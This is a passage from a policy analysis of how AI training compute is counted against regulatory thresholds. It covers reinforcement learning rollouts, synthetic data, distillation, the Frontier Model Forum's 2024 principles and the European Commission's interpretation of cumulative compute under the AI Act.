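The implied utilization of 35 percent for the 405B model is a little below the 38 to 43 percent that Meta reported. Including attention operations raises the total to about 4.07 × 10^25 FLOP and the implied utilization to 37 percent. Stoppages could account for the remaining gap if the chip hours include them.

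The two methods agree less well for the smaller models. Assuming 40 percent utilisation for the 8B model would give 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP, almost three times the architecture count. Attention accounts for some of this gap, since it adds proportionally more work in small models, but there is no explanation for the rest in Meta's model card. The hours may include work besides the main training run, or the smaller models may have used the chips less efficiently. The same could be true of the Commission's Model H, which is smaller still. At 14 percent utilisation, its total would be 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP instead of 6.6 × 10^23.

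### Choosing a method

Before training begins, counting operations from the architecture is usually better than counting them from chips and time, because the developer can only predict how efficiently the chips will run. The architecture count is also better after training if the model is a fairly standard transformer and the developer knows how many tokens it processed.

Chip hours are still useful as a check, because they set a ceiling on the number of operations without any assumption about utilisation. If someone mistakenly used all 671 billion of DeepSeek-V3's parameters in 6PD, the result would be 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP. The chips could have done less than a third of that in the reported time, even at their full 8-bit speed.

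The chip method is more useful when the number of operations is hard to derive from the design. Erben and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program, which ran its network many times to evaluate positions. Chip hours include all of those runs, so nobody has to list them. The developer still needs a realistic utilisation figure. Ideally this comes from measurements on the chips, because the usual way of calculating it requires the missing operation count.

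Chip hours are less suitable when a rule counts some operations and excludes others. Logs generally show that a chip was busy, not which technique it was working on, so a developer might have to run the excluded work on separate machines. A developer's own logs also don't cover work on another company's hardware, such as generating synthetic data with a rented model.

The Commission lets a developer choose the method that suits what it is estimating. A developer could therefore calculate pretraining compute from the model's architecture and reinforcement learning compute from chip hours, with a separate utilisation figure for reinforcement learning because it often uses chips less efficiently.

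## Compute spent outside the pretraining run

Applying 6PD to the pretraining data counts only the compute for one run of one model. Developers also use compute to generate and grade rollouts, write synthetic data and train teacher models. The same arithmetic covers this work if it counts forward passes separately from training. Generating or reading a token needs only a forward pass, which takes about 2P operations, while training on a token takes about 6P.

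### Reinforcement learning

In each round of reinforcement learning, the model usually makes several attempts at each problem. If these rollouts contain G tokens in all and the model then trains on T tokens, the round takes:

C = 2PG + 6PT

*Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) counts reinforcement learning this way. If the developer trains once on every rollout, G and T are equal and the total compute is 8P per token. Training still takes the full 6P because the chips have to repeat the forward pass to produce intermediate results that the backward pass uses and generation software does not normally keep.

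Developers often discard rollouts, which makes G larger than T. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes the procedure for a reasoning model with 35 billion active parameters. The model first attempts each problem 16 times, and a problem stays in the pool only if 5 to 80 percent of the attempts succeed. The model then attempts each remaining problem 128 more times, and only those it solves in 10 to 80 percent of these new attempts go into training. Both filters remove problems that the model almost always or almost never solves, because it has little to learn from them.

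Suppose 1,000 problems enter a round, 400 pass the first check and 300 pass the second. Rollouts average 10,000 tokens, and training uses only the later attempts.

- **Generation:** 1,000 × 16 + 400 × 128 = 67,200 rollouts, or 672 million tokens. At 2P per token, this takes 4.7 × 10^19 FLOP.
- **Training:** 300 × 128 = 38,400 rollouts, or 384 million tokens. At 6P per token, this takes 8.1 × 10^19 FLOP.

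The total is 1.28 × 10^20 FLOP. Counting 8P per token for only the rollouts used in training would give 1.08 × 10^20, which is 16 percent too low. Leaving out generation would make the total 37 percent too low. The error can be much larger on hard problems. If a model needs 50 attempts to find one correct solution and trains only on that solution, generation takes about 100P operations for each token of the solution, compared with 6P for training.

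Some methods also run each rollout through a reference model, a frozen copy that helps keep training from changing the model too much. This adds another 2P, so *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* counts 10P per token for GRPO, a common method that scores each rollout against others for the same problem. *Neural Thickets* (2026) counts 8P for GRPO with a reference model, because it includes one forward pass of the trained model instead of two. It counts 14P for PPO, an older method that trains a second network to predict scores.

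The compute used for grading depends on the method. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) treats it as negligible when a fixed rule checks the answer, but substantial when another model does the scoring. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes a model for legal, tax and news work. During training, AI judges extracted factual claims from each of the model's research reports, which alone took several calls, and checked them against the cited documents. If a judge is as large as the model in training and reads every rollout five times, grading adds 10P per token, more than generation and training together. Learned reward models, which predict how good an answer is, also take compute to train.

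*Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) puts a model's own training into one formula:

C = 6P × (pretraining tokens + midtraining tokens) + 8P × rollout tokens + 6P × mixed-in tokens

Midtraining is further training on selected text before reinforcement learning. The mixed-in tokens are ordinary text that the developer adds during reinforcement learning. The formula excludes the compute that any other model used to grade the rollouts or write the training data.

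### Synthetic data

Generating synthetic data takes 2P operations per token, where P is the number of parameters in the model that generates the text. The token count should include prompts and rejected text. Training a model on this data then takes 6P operations per token, where P is now the trained model's parameter count. The 6PD estimate for the trained model already includes this compute.

Generating text with a large model can therefore take more compute than training a smaller model on it. Suppose a model with 100 billion active parameters generates a trillion tokens for a student with 10 billion. Generation takes 2 × 10^23 FLOP, while one pass of training takes 6 × 10^22. If the developer rejects half the text, it has to generate two trillion tokens, which doubles the generation compute. If the developer keeps all the text and trains on it once, generation and training take equal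 compute when the generator has three times as many active parameters as the student.

For phi-4, a small Microsoft model trained on text from OpenAI's GPT-4o, Epoch AI puts data generation at about 25 percent of the pretraining compute budget. Epoch calls this a relatively extreme case. By contrast, Microsoft AI used no synthetic text in pretraining MAI-Thinking-1.

The size of a finished dataset does not always reflect the compute used to make it. A model that rates documents for quality also has to process the ones it rejects. The software company Cursor had AI agents delete features from working programs so that its coding model, Composer 2.5, could practise rebuilding them. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports 25 times as many synthetic tasks as for the previous version. The description of such a task may be short even if an agent processed a lot of code to create it.

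### Distillation

In the classic form of distillation, the teacher model assigns a probability to every possible next token at each point in the training text, and the student model is trained to match those probabilities. This can greatly reduce the training the student needs. DistilBERT, an early example that Epoch AI cites, kept 97 percent of its teacher's capabilities with 3 percent of the training compute.

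A full count has three parts. The table uses a hypothetical student with 20 billion active parameters that trains on 10 trillion tokens. Its teacher has 200 billion active parameters and trained on 20 trillion tokens.

| Work | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Training the student | 6 × (2 × 10^10) × 10^13 | 1.2 × 10^24 |
| Running the teacher on the student's data | 2 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13 | 4.0 × 10^24 |
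| Training the teacher | 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) | 2.4 × 10^25 |

The student's total is 1.2 × 10^24, 5.2 × 10^24 or 2.9 × 10^25 FLOP, depending on how much of the teacher's work a counting rule includes. Only the last figure exceeds 10^25. If teacher and student train together on the same text, the forward pass is already part of the teacher's training and should count only once.

Newer distillation methods train the student on its own output. The student generates text (2P), the teacher scores it (2P, using the teacher's parameter count) and the student trains on it (6P), for a total of 10P per token if the models are the same size. DeepSeek used this approach for its V4 models in 2026, after training separate specialists with reinforcement learning. Cursor used the model as its own teacher for parts of some rollouts, by inserting a hint and training the model to respond as if it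 had seen the hint.

Developers may never release the teacher models they use to train a final model. For DeepSeek-V3.2, DeepSeek (2025) trained specialist models in areas such as mathematics, programming and web search, using large-scale reinforcement learning for each, and then trained the final model on their output. Microsoft AI did the same with three specialists and finished with a light round of reinforcement learning. Counting only that last round would miss most of the reinforcement learning used to produce the released model.

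### Why this work is harder to log

Generation usually runs on different machines from training. In Microsoft AI's largest reinforcement learning job, 4,096 chips generated rollouts and 768 trained the model, so a log from the training chips alone would cover 16 percent of the hardware. If training uses every rollout once, generation accounts for only a quarter of the operations, and each generating chip would have averaged one sixteenth as many operations as a training chip. That difference would be smaller if some rollouts were discarded.

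Chips that generate rollouts do less arithmetic because they produce them one token at a time and spend much of their time moving data from memory. In the Epoch AI study *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assume 5 to 20 percent utilisation for reinforcement learning and 15 to 35 percent for pretraining. Their appendix gives 1 to 10 percent for reinforcement learning and does not explain the difference. A million H100 chip-hours would come to between 1.8 × 10^23 and 7.1 × 10^23 FLOP at 5 to 20 percent utilisation, but only 3.6 × 10^22 at 1 percent. Assuming 40 percent, a typical figure for pretraining, would give 1.4 × 10^24.

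Counting tokens avoids that problem, but adding up the tokens in every request would greatly overstate the compute used when a model works with tools. After each step, the model sends the whole conversation so far back to the server, which stores earlier results so that it doesn't have to recalculate them. Microsoft AI reports that its servers retrieved 97 to 98 percent of this repeated material from storage.

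It can also be unclear which model to attribute compute to. One teacher, judge or dataset may serve several projects, and adding all of its compute to each project's total would count the same operations several times across the company. Microsoft AI took successful rollouts from runs that had crashed, or that used an older base model, and trained newer models on them. A log of the newer models' final training would therefore omit the compute used to generate those rollouts.

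The compute behind purchased outputs is even harder to estimate, because the buyer knows how many tokens it received but usually not the size of the model that generated them. Sometimes the uncertainty doesn't matter much. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's report that the Chinese developer MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude. If each exchange had 2,000 tokens and the model had 100 billion active parameters, generating them took about 5 × 10^21 FLOP. Making both assumptions ten times larger gives 5 × 10^23 FLOP, still far below 10^25. The compute used to train the model that generated the outputs could be much greater, and the buyer cannot calculate it.

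### Research compute and final runs

Developers also run many experiments before final training, which here includes both pretraining and post-training. Denain and Wu compared three companies' spending on research and development compute with the estimated cost of final training for the models those companies released.

| Company | Spending period | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final training runs |
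|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The spending figures for MiniMax and Z.ai, another Chinese developer, come from documents for their stock market listings in January 2026. The OpenAI figures are Epoch AI's earlier estimates. For the two Chinese companies, Denain and Wu took each model's operation count, mostly from Epoch AI's database, converted it to chip hours using an assumed utilisation, and multiplied those hours by a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. To show the uncertainty, they repeated the calculation 50,000 times with different values. They also matched spending to models released about a quarter later, since companies pay for the compute before a model comes out.

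The shares are rough. MiniMax's depends heavily on the cost of training a video model, Hailuo 02, which could have been anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to 12.2 percent, though that is too low because the company's total still includes research on them. Z.ai reported only what it paid outside providers, so its true share may be lower than 12.3 percent. The shares are also based on spending rather than operations. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs, so final runs probably make up a larger share of operations than of spending.

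Even allowing for these errors, final runs seem to be a minority of research spending at all three companies. However, a regulator cannot use the remainder to determine how much to add to a particular model's total, because it includes basic research and unreleased models and leaves out teacher models trained in earlier periods.

### Reinforcement learning compared with pretraining

Few developers have published a ratio of reinforcement learning to pretraining, and those that have do not all measure the same thing.

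| Model | Date | Compared with pretraining | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | January 2025 | Reinforcement learning used about 20% as much compute | Epoch AI |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | Reinforcement learning was "at pretraining scale" | xAI |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | Post-training budget was more than 10% of pretraining cost | DeepSeek |
| Composer 1.5 | February 2026 | Post-training used more compute | Cursor |
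| Composer 2.5 | May 2026 | Further training used about 5.7 times as much compute | Calculated from Cursor's figure |

DeepSeek's ratio compares costs. If cost means chip time, and reinforcement learning ran at 5 to 20 percent utilisation while pretraining ran at 35 percent, then reinforcement learning that cost exactly 10 percent as much as pretraining would have performed only 1.4 to 5.7 percent as many operations.

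xAI's *Grok 4* (2025) mentions a cluster of 200,000 chips but gives no numerical ratio. Palazzolo, in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, reports xAI as saying that it used ten times as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as for Grok 3. "Pretraining scale" could refer to chips or chip time instead of operations. Epoch AI's estimate for all of Grok 4's training, about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, is only slightly above its 4.6 × 10^26 for Grok 3. If the two models had similar pretraining, that leaves little room for an equal number of operations in reinforcement learning.

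The clearest claims come from Cursor, which starts with pretrained models. For Composer 1.5, it increased reinforcement learning twentyfold on the same base model, according to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026). Composer 2.5 builds on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and Cursor attributes 85 percent of the model's compute to additional training and reinforcement learning. The remaining 15 percent presumably represents Kimi's own training. The 85 percent includes further training on code, so the share for reinforcement learning alone is lower. These figures show that post-training can use more compute than pretraining, but Cursor may not be typical of the largest developers because it specialises in coding and takes its base model from another company.

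### One total for different kinds of compute

Epoch AI argued in 2025 that the sum of all these operations is a poor measure of what a model can do. Its main example compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, a reasoning model probably built on it. Scores rose from 48 to 77 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and from 50 to 95 percent on the hardest level of a mathematics test. Epoch AI guessed that the added training used less than 10 percent as much compute as GPT-4o's pretraining, and thought the same amount of extra pretraining would have made almost no difference. A model could therefore stay well below a compute threshold and still be more capable than models above it.

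Epoch AI also objects that compute totals often omit teacher models, synthetic data and reward models, and that tools such as web search improve a finished model without further training. It still considers compute useful for choosing which models to examine.

The o1 comparison is only suggestive. Outsiders don't know how much compute o1 took and can't be certain that GPT-4o was its base. The version tested also did much more reasoning before each answer, so some of the improvement came from compute spent after training.

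Newer results also support the claim that operations differ in value, but they suggest that the advantage of reinforcement learning shrinks as developers do more of it. Microsoft AI describes its gains as log-linear, meaning each tenfold increase in compute yields about the same improvement. An extra operation is therefore worth only about a tenth as much after a tenfold increase as before it. The large gain for o1 came when reinforcement learning was still a small part of training. A developer that divides its compute well will add reinforcement learning only until more pretraining would help just as much.

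*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* tested this trade-off with small language models trained on chess. The researchers took models at different points in pretraining, gave each a different amount of reinforcement learning, and looked for the best result at each level of total compute. For the smallest of the four model sizes, with 20 million parameters, more pretraining was the better choice when total compute was low, but the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5 to 32 percent as the total grew.

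The answer also depended on how success was measured. Reinforcement learning consistently improved the chance of solving a puzzle on the first attempt. For the larger models, though, it did little to improve the chance of solving one at least once in 16 attempts, and extra pretraining often helped more. Chess puzzles are a narrow task and the models were tiny by current standards, but a smaller experiment with a mathematics model also found that longer pretraining made later reinforcement learning more effective. *A technical report on Composer 2* also reports, at commercial scale, that lower pretraining loss led to better results after reinforcement learning.

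A regulator couldn't correct the total by multiplying reinforcement learning operations by a constant, because the right multiplier would change with the amount of pretraining, the amount of reinforcement learning already done and the ability in question. Separate figures for pretraining, reinforcement learning and work by other models would preserve more information, and a developer that has calculated a total properly already has those figures.

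## What the Frontier Model Forum recommends

The Frontier Model Forum published *Measuring Training Compute* on 2 May 2024, about six months after the US executive order set its threshold at 10^26 operations. The Forum then had only its four founding members. The brief consists of a short introduction and seven principles, with no formula, worked example or threshold of its own.

The Forum wrote its recommendations because compute thresholds are supposed to match safety measures to a model's capabilities consistently and objectively, which they can't do if two developers count the same training run differently. The Forum would prefer thresholds based on capabilities, however, and accepts compute only "until alternatives are matured". One candidate is pretraining loss, which OpenAI, a Forum member, has since proposed as a shared metric in *Perplexity and Intelligence*.

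Until then, the Forum suggests using compute as one of several triggers for testing a model directly. Crossing a threshold would be a reason to examine a model but would not show that it is dangerous. Error matters less for a trigger than for a hard limit, which helps explain why some of the principles are loose.

### Every operation counts the same

The Forum recommends counting every operation equally, whether integer or floating-point and whatever its precision, because it considers the total number of operations the main driver of capabilities. It acknowledges that a low-precision operation is less work for the chip.

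Suppose a developer performs 1.6 × 10^25 operations in an 8-bit format. Under the Forum's rule, the total is 1.6 × 10^25, which is above the EU's threshold of 10^25. A regulator who weighted each operation by its bit length relative to 16 bits would get 8 × 10^24, which is below the threshold. For the same number of operations in a 4-bit format, the weighted total would be 4 × 10^24.

If operations count equally at every precision, developers also reach a threshold sooner as they move to lower-precision arithmetic. At 40 percent utilisation, 10,000 H100s need about 29 days to perform 10^25 operations in 16-bit arithmetic. In 8-bit arithmetic, they would need about 15 days at the same utilisation, because the peak speed doubles.

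The Forum's reasoning is sound as long as shorter numbers do little harm to training. The brief mentions only 16-bit and 8-bit formats, as examples, but some entries in a June 2026 round of training benchmarks used 4-bit formats, according to Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.0*. If rounding errors in 4-bit formats make each operation less useful, counting all operations equally will overstate what the training achieved. Equal counting is cruder than weighting operations by format, but much easier to apply, because weighting would require regulators to agree on a weight for every new format, and the right weight might differ between models.

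### Choosing a method

The Forum accepts training compute figures either counted from the model's architecture or estimated from hardware use. It considers the architecture count more precise and often preferable. It suggests that companies might first use the hardware method to identify which models need a closer look, then decide whether the extra precision is worth the additional work.

In the Forum's version of the hardware method, a developer multiplies the number of chip-days by the chip's peak rate of operations. The calculation has no utilisation factor, so the result is an upper bound on the work done rather than an estimate of it.

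An upper bound on training compute can show that a model falls below a threshold. One H100 running for a day at its 16-bit peak would perform about 8.5 × 10^19 operations, so reaching 10^25 would take about 117,000 chip-days. A developer that used 2,000 of these chips for 58 days of 16-bit training (116,000 chip-days) cannot have crossed that threshold and doesn't need to calculate anything else.

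Reporting a training total that assumes the chips ran at full speed can be badly misleading. On that assumption, Meta's 30.84 million chip hours for Llama 3.1 405B come to 1.10 × 10^26 operations, which is over the threshold in the US executive order. Counting operations from the model's architecture gives 3.79 × 10^25, well under half that threshold. For the 70B model, the two methods give 2.5 × 10^25 and 6.3 × 10^24, which fall on opposite sides of the EU's threshold.

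The sensible way to apply this principle is to start with the upper bound and calculate from the architecture if the bound exceeds the threshold. The Forum hints at this procedure but doesn't prescribe it. It calls both methods valid and doesn't ask developers to state which one they used, so Meta could have reported either figure for the 405B model and complied with the Forum's brief.

"Peak operations" is also ambiguous, because a chip has a different peak for each number format. DeepSeek-V3's pretraining hours give an upper bound of 9.5 × 10^24 operations at the 16-bit peak, but DeepSeek did most of the matrix multiplication in an 8-bit format, for which the bound is 1.9 × 10^25. A developer who used the wrong peak would conclude too early that the model was below the threshold. Hardwareluxx reports that MLCommons, the consortium behind the MLPerf benchmarks, has begun listing the number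 format with each result and will require it in future rounds. The Forum has no such requirement.

### Recomputation

The Forum recommends leaving recomputation out of the compute count because, in its view, repeating operations only avoids storing their results and does not make the model more capable.

Full recomputation raises the operation count from 6PD to 8PD, and partial recomputation gives a count between the two. With full recomputation, a model with 100 billion parameters reaches 10^25 operations after 12.5 trillion tokens if the developer counts the recomputed operations, and after 16.7 trillion if the developer leaves them out.

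Leaving recomputation out of the total is probably the easiest of the seven principles to defend. Recomputation only reproduces values that were already calculated. If it were counted, two developers could train identical models and report totals a third apart just because one had chips with more memory.

The principle affects hardware estimates too, because a developer who makes one has to choose a utilisation figure that excludes the repeated operations.

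### Discarded versions and branches

Developers try out different versions of a model and abandon most of them. The Forum would exclude the compute spent on abandoned versions, because information from them "is not explicitly included in the final model".

Suppose a developer trains three candidate versions with 3 × 10^24 operations each, picks the best, and trains it for another 6 × 10^24. Under the Forum's recommendation, the developer would count only the operations used to train the chosen version, which are 9 × 10^24 of the 1.5 × 10^25 it performed. If it had instead averaged the parameters of the three candidates, it would count all 1.5 × 10^25, because it would have discarded none of them.

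Without the word "explicitly", the recommendation would also cover failed experiments, because they improve the final model by showing the developer which settings and data to use. The excluded compute can be substantial. Epoch AI estimates that final training runs accounted for only about a tenth of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024.

There is still a good case for the exclusion. The lessons from an experiment may benefit a dozen later models, and nobody has a convincing way to divide its compute among them. Adding the full amount to each model's total would count the same operations many times. A company that ran more experiments would also report a higher total than a luckier competitor with an equally capable model.

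The principle is harder to apply when a developer abandons a model but keeps something it produced, as Microsoft AI did with successful rollouts from crashed runs. The Forum excludes the compute used for discarded versions on the grounds that no information from them goes into the final model. When some information does carry over, the rule still excludes that compute, but the reason behind it implies that at least some should count. The rule and its reason rarely conflicted in 2024.

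### What counts as one model

Many AI products combine several models. The Forum would treat them as one model only if the developer has trained them together end to end, at least partly. End-to-end training uses the error in the final output to adjust all the components together. A chat model and a separate safety filter that checks its answers would count as two models, each with its own compute total.

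A short period of joint training can therefore change the total greatly. For example, one developer might have a language model trained with 7 × 10^24 operations and an image model trained with 4 × 10^24. If one model only passes its output to the other, neither reaches 10^25. If the developer connects them and trains the combination for another 10^23 operations, the result is a single model with a total of 1.11 × 10^25, of which the joint training makes up less than 1 percent.

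The Forum writes that such a combination should count as an individual model "with all the resulting computation", which presumably includes the earlier training of the parts. "Resulting" could also mean only the computation done after the parts were combined, which is 10^23 operations in this example. The Forum probably did not mean this, because a developer could then assemble a very large model from components and report almost none of the computation used to train it.

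The principle gives developers a clear technical test, but it does not count a large system's total training compute if its parts never train together. A service could send each question to one of five specialised models, each trained with 9 × 10^24 operations. The company would have used 4.5 × 10^25 operations to train them, but no single model would exceed 10^25. That may be reasonable if each answer is only as good as the best single model could give, but less so if the models work on a problem together and achieve more than any of them could alone.

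### Approximations under 5 percent

The Forum would accept approximations that together change the total by less than 5 percent. For example, a developer could leave out minor operations within each pass, such as looking up embeddings, adding biases, normalising values between layers, and choosing experts in a mixture-of-experts model. These are tedious to count and make little difference to the total for a large model.

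Five percent of a large model's training compute can still be a lot of compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, it is about 2 × 10^24 operations, nearly three times what Meta used to train the 8B model. For a model at the US order's threshold of 10^26 operations, it is 5 × 10^24.

The limit applies to all the approximations combined, so a developer can't leave out 3 percent in one place and 4 percent in another. It also rules out the simple formula, 6PD, for some models. For Llama 3.1 405B, the attention operations that 6PD omits are roughly 7 percent of the total, perhaps slightly less, and longer contexts would push them well over the limit.

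Near a threshold, a permitted approximation can determine whether the reported count falls above or below it. A developer whose full count is 1.04 × 10^25 could leave out 4.9 percent of it and report 9.9 × 10^24, which is below 10^25. The Forum doesn't recommend erring on the high side in such cases or repeating the calculation with the small terms included.

The 5 percent limit is also hard to reconcile with the hardware method, which gives nearly three times the architecture count for the 405B model. The Forum presumably meant the limit to apply only to architecture counts. "Any approximations" might cover leaving out a brief round of post-training, if it used less than 5 percent of the compute. None of the examples in the brief is a whole stage of training, so the Forum may not have considered this case.

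### Reporting the best variant

The last principle concerns which models a developer reports rather than how it counts operations. Developers often produce many post-trained variants of one base model. If several of them exceed a compute threshold, the Forum recommends reporting only the best one in a fixed period, such as six months. It argues that assessing and reporting on every variant would be extremely expensive and add little information.

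The developer may decide which variant is "best" using public benchmarks, private benchmarks, its own overall judgement or "other criteria specified". Outsiders cannot check a choice based on a private benchmark. The best variant also might not be the one that used the most compute or poses the greatest risk.

Consider a base model trained with 1.1 × 10^26 operations and released in three variants:

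| Variant | Added training (FLOP) | Total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| General assistant | 5 × 10^24 | 1.15 × 10^26 |
| Cybersecurity model | 1 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^26 |
| Coding model | 6 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^26 |

All three models exceed 10^26. If the developer considers the general assistant best, it reports 1.15 × 10^26, and the regulator may not learn about the variant with almost 50 percent more compute or about the cybersecurity model, which it might most want to examine. The Forum lets the developer decide whether to file extra reports on variants of particular interest, such as widely deployed ones.

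The effort required is a much stronger argument against testing every variant for safety than against reporting every variant's compute. Thorough tests of a single variant can take experts weeks, while adding its post-training compute to a known total for the base model takes little work. A regulator could ask for compute figures on every variant and a full assessment of only one, but the Forum treats assessment and reporting together.

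### What the brief leaves open

The Forum does not address synthetic data, rollouts or distillation. Its existing principles don't settle how to count them, and in places suggest opposite answers. In distillation, a teacher model's output puts information into the student, so the reasoning about discarded branches would favour including at least some of the teacher's compute. But if the two models never train together end to end, they would have separate totals under the principle on what counts as one model.

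It is unclear whether generating rollouts is part of training. Counting it raises the total from 6P to 8P operations per token, even if the developer discards no rollouts. The recomputation principle doesn't settle the question, because it concerns results recalculated during the backward pass, and generation produces new text.

These gaps mattered less in May 2024, when pretraining still accounted for most training compute and OpenAI had not yet released its first reasoning model. Epoch AI has since criticised regulatory frameworks for similar omissions.

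A hypothetical example shows how much each choice can matter. A developer trains a model with 100 billion active parameters on 14 trillion tokens, using full recomputation. A model twice the size generates some of the training text, and the developer then does a moderate amount of reinforcement learning.

| Work | FLOP | Treatment under the brief |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 8.4 × 10^24 | Included |
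| Training on 0.5 trillion rollout tokens | 3 × 10^23 | Included |
| Generating 1 trillion rollout tokens | 2 × 10^23 | Not addressed |
| Generating 2 trillion tokens of synthetic data | 8 × 10^23 | Not addressed |
| Recomputation during pretraining | 2.8 × 10^24 | Excluded |
| Discarded branches | 3 × 10^24 | Excluded |
| Separate safety filter | 2 × 10^23 | Separate model |

The items that clearly count add up to 8.7 × 10^24 operations. Including the two that the Forum doesn't address raises the total to 9.7 × 10^24, still just below 10^25. Adding the items the Forum explicitly excludes raises it to 1.57 × 10^25, so for this developer those exclusions determine whether the total passes 10^25. The two unaddressed items would also matter if the model that wrote the synthetic data had 300 billion active parameters instead of 200 billion, because the total including them but not the excluded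 items would then be 1.01 × 10^25.

The brief also gives little guidance on reporting, although the Forum introduces it as a step towards standards for how developers "measure and report" training compute. Apart from the principle on variants, the Forum gives no format for a report. It does not ask developers for separate figures for each stage, the inputs to the calculation, a margin of error or the name of the method. It also does not discuss when they should report or to whom.

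The Forum's seven principles do not provide for outside checks by a regulator or an auditor, and the Forum does not recommend that companies publish their compute figures. A company could therefore follow all seven principles without disclosing a figure to anyone outside the company.

### The brief's standing

The principles are voluntary. The Forum attributes them to "expert consensus" but doesn't name the experts, describe how they reached agreement or mention any dissent. Several of the arguments are convincing without that authority. Other claims, such as that operations matter equally at any precision, depend on evidence the Forum doesn't provide, which makes them harder to assess.

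Industry groups soon tried to get the principles into regulation. In 2024 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, proposed requiring companies to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations (Akin Gump, *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*). The software trade association SIIA (2024) asked BIS to mirror the Forum's principles in deciding which models to cover, and wrote that the Forum's members had "aligned on" them. CCIA (2024), which represents computer and communications companies, also recommended drawing on the principles.

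These comments are evidence that the industry found the principles acceptable as a basis for regulation, but they don't show that the companies already used them in their own accounts. In the same comment, CCIA wanted the rule to exempt the reported information from freedom-of-information requests, so its support for a common counting method evidently did not extend to publishing the counts.

The Forum has not replaced or revised the brief. In September 2026, it was still the only item about measuring compute on the Forum's publications list. Unlike the compute brief, the Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* was released with a version number, a plan for updates and a public comment period running to 21 December 2026.

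### Compute in the Forum's later work

Later Forum publications discuss what compute is useful for but don't return to how to count it. The brief *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (February 2025) compares several kinds of threshold that developers might use in their own safety policies. It describes compute as relatively straightforward to measure, but an "imperfect proxy for risk" that is at best an initial filter.

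The Forum warns that a compute threshold can miss small but dangerous models as algorithms improve. It can also overwhelm evaluators with large models that have only harmless abilities. The 2024 brief was more positive and called compute a useful proxy for capabilities, but not for risk. The two positions are compatible because a very capable model may pose little risk if its abilities are harmless or its safeguards are good.

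By February 2025, capability thresholds had become the most common type of threshold in developers' safety frameworks. These are levels of ability, such as being able to give clear instructions for making a highly lethal pathogen, at which a model might pose an unacceptable risk without safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum regards them as a compromise because they are more closely related to risk than compute is, and easier to measure than the probability of a disaster. Its *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) makes the same judgement about biological risks, but notes that compute can serve as a proxy before a model exists.

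The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) surveyed its members' safety frameworks in June 2025, by which time all six members had published one. It found two main types of threshold, neither based on the number of operations used in training. One type concerns capabilities that could enable extreme harm, and the other concerns whether safeguards have reduced the risk enough for the developer to continue training or release the model.

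Compute can help developers decide earlier in the process which models need a full assessment. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), some developers, especially those with many separate research groups, may set a basic FLOP threshold below which a model can skip the full assessment. They would make exceptions for specialised models, such as those trained mainly on biological sequences. Assessment teams may also consider expected compute alongside "compute multipliers", improvements in algorithms or architecture that get more capability from each operation. A planned run that uses as many operations as its predecessor could therefore still need a full assessment.

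The Forum does not give a value for this internal threshold or a rule for counting compute. A company that uses compute only to sort its own models can use any method it applies consistently, even one that is wrong by a factor of two. But a regulator comparing several companies against a fixed legal limit needs them all to count the same way, and the Forum has offered nothing more detailed for that purpose than the seven principles of 2024.

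## How European and academic counting rules differ from the Forum's

The Frontier Model Forum left synthetic data, rollouts and distillation out of its 2024 brief. The European Commission had to address them because the EU AI Act applies its 10^25 threshold to the "cumulative" compute used to train a model, without defining "cumulative". Recital 111, in the Act's explanatory preamble, comes closest to defining it. The recital includes activities meant to improve a model before deployment, such as pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The Commission published its own interpretation on 18 July 2025, in an annex to its guidelines on general-purpose models.

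The guidelines do not bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. However, they "will guide enforcement", according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The Commission's download page, *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), shows no version later than the 2025 one. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) gives two 2026 dates for the guidelines, but these are probably mistakes, since it describes the 2025 criterion.

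### Two definitions of training compute

The Commission gives "training compute" two meanings. For a model without systemic risk, it is the compute "directly contributing to parameter updates". For a model with systemic risk, it is the cumulative amount, which also includes compute used for tasks such as generating training data. A developer should also use the cumulative amount to determine whether a model poses systemic risk.

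The narrower meaning matters for small models because it applies to the Commission's rough criterion of 10^23 FLOP for calling a model general-purpose. Suppose a model with 2 billion parameters trains on 8 trillion tokens, which takes 9.6 × 10^22 FLOP. Another model, with 100 billion active parameters, generated a trillion tokens for the dataset, which took 2 × 10^23 FLOP. The cumulative amount is about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, but only the 9.6 × 10^22 counts toward the criterion, so the small model falls just under it.

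### What goes into the cumulative total

The Commission thought it could not list every technique because techniques change too quickly, so it set a general rule that developers should count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. Compute used for a new technique therefore counts until the Commission excludes it. The Forum has no such default, so a developer following its brief has to guess whether to count a new technique.

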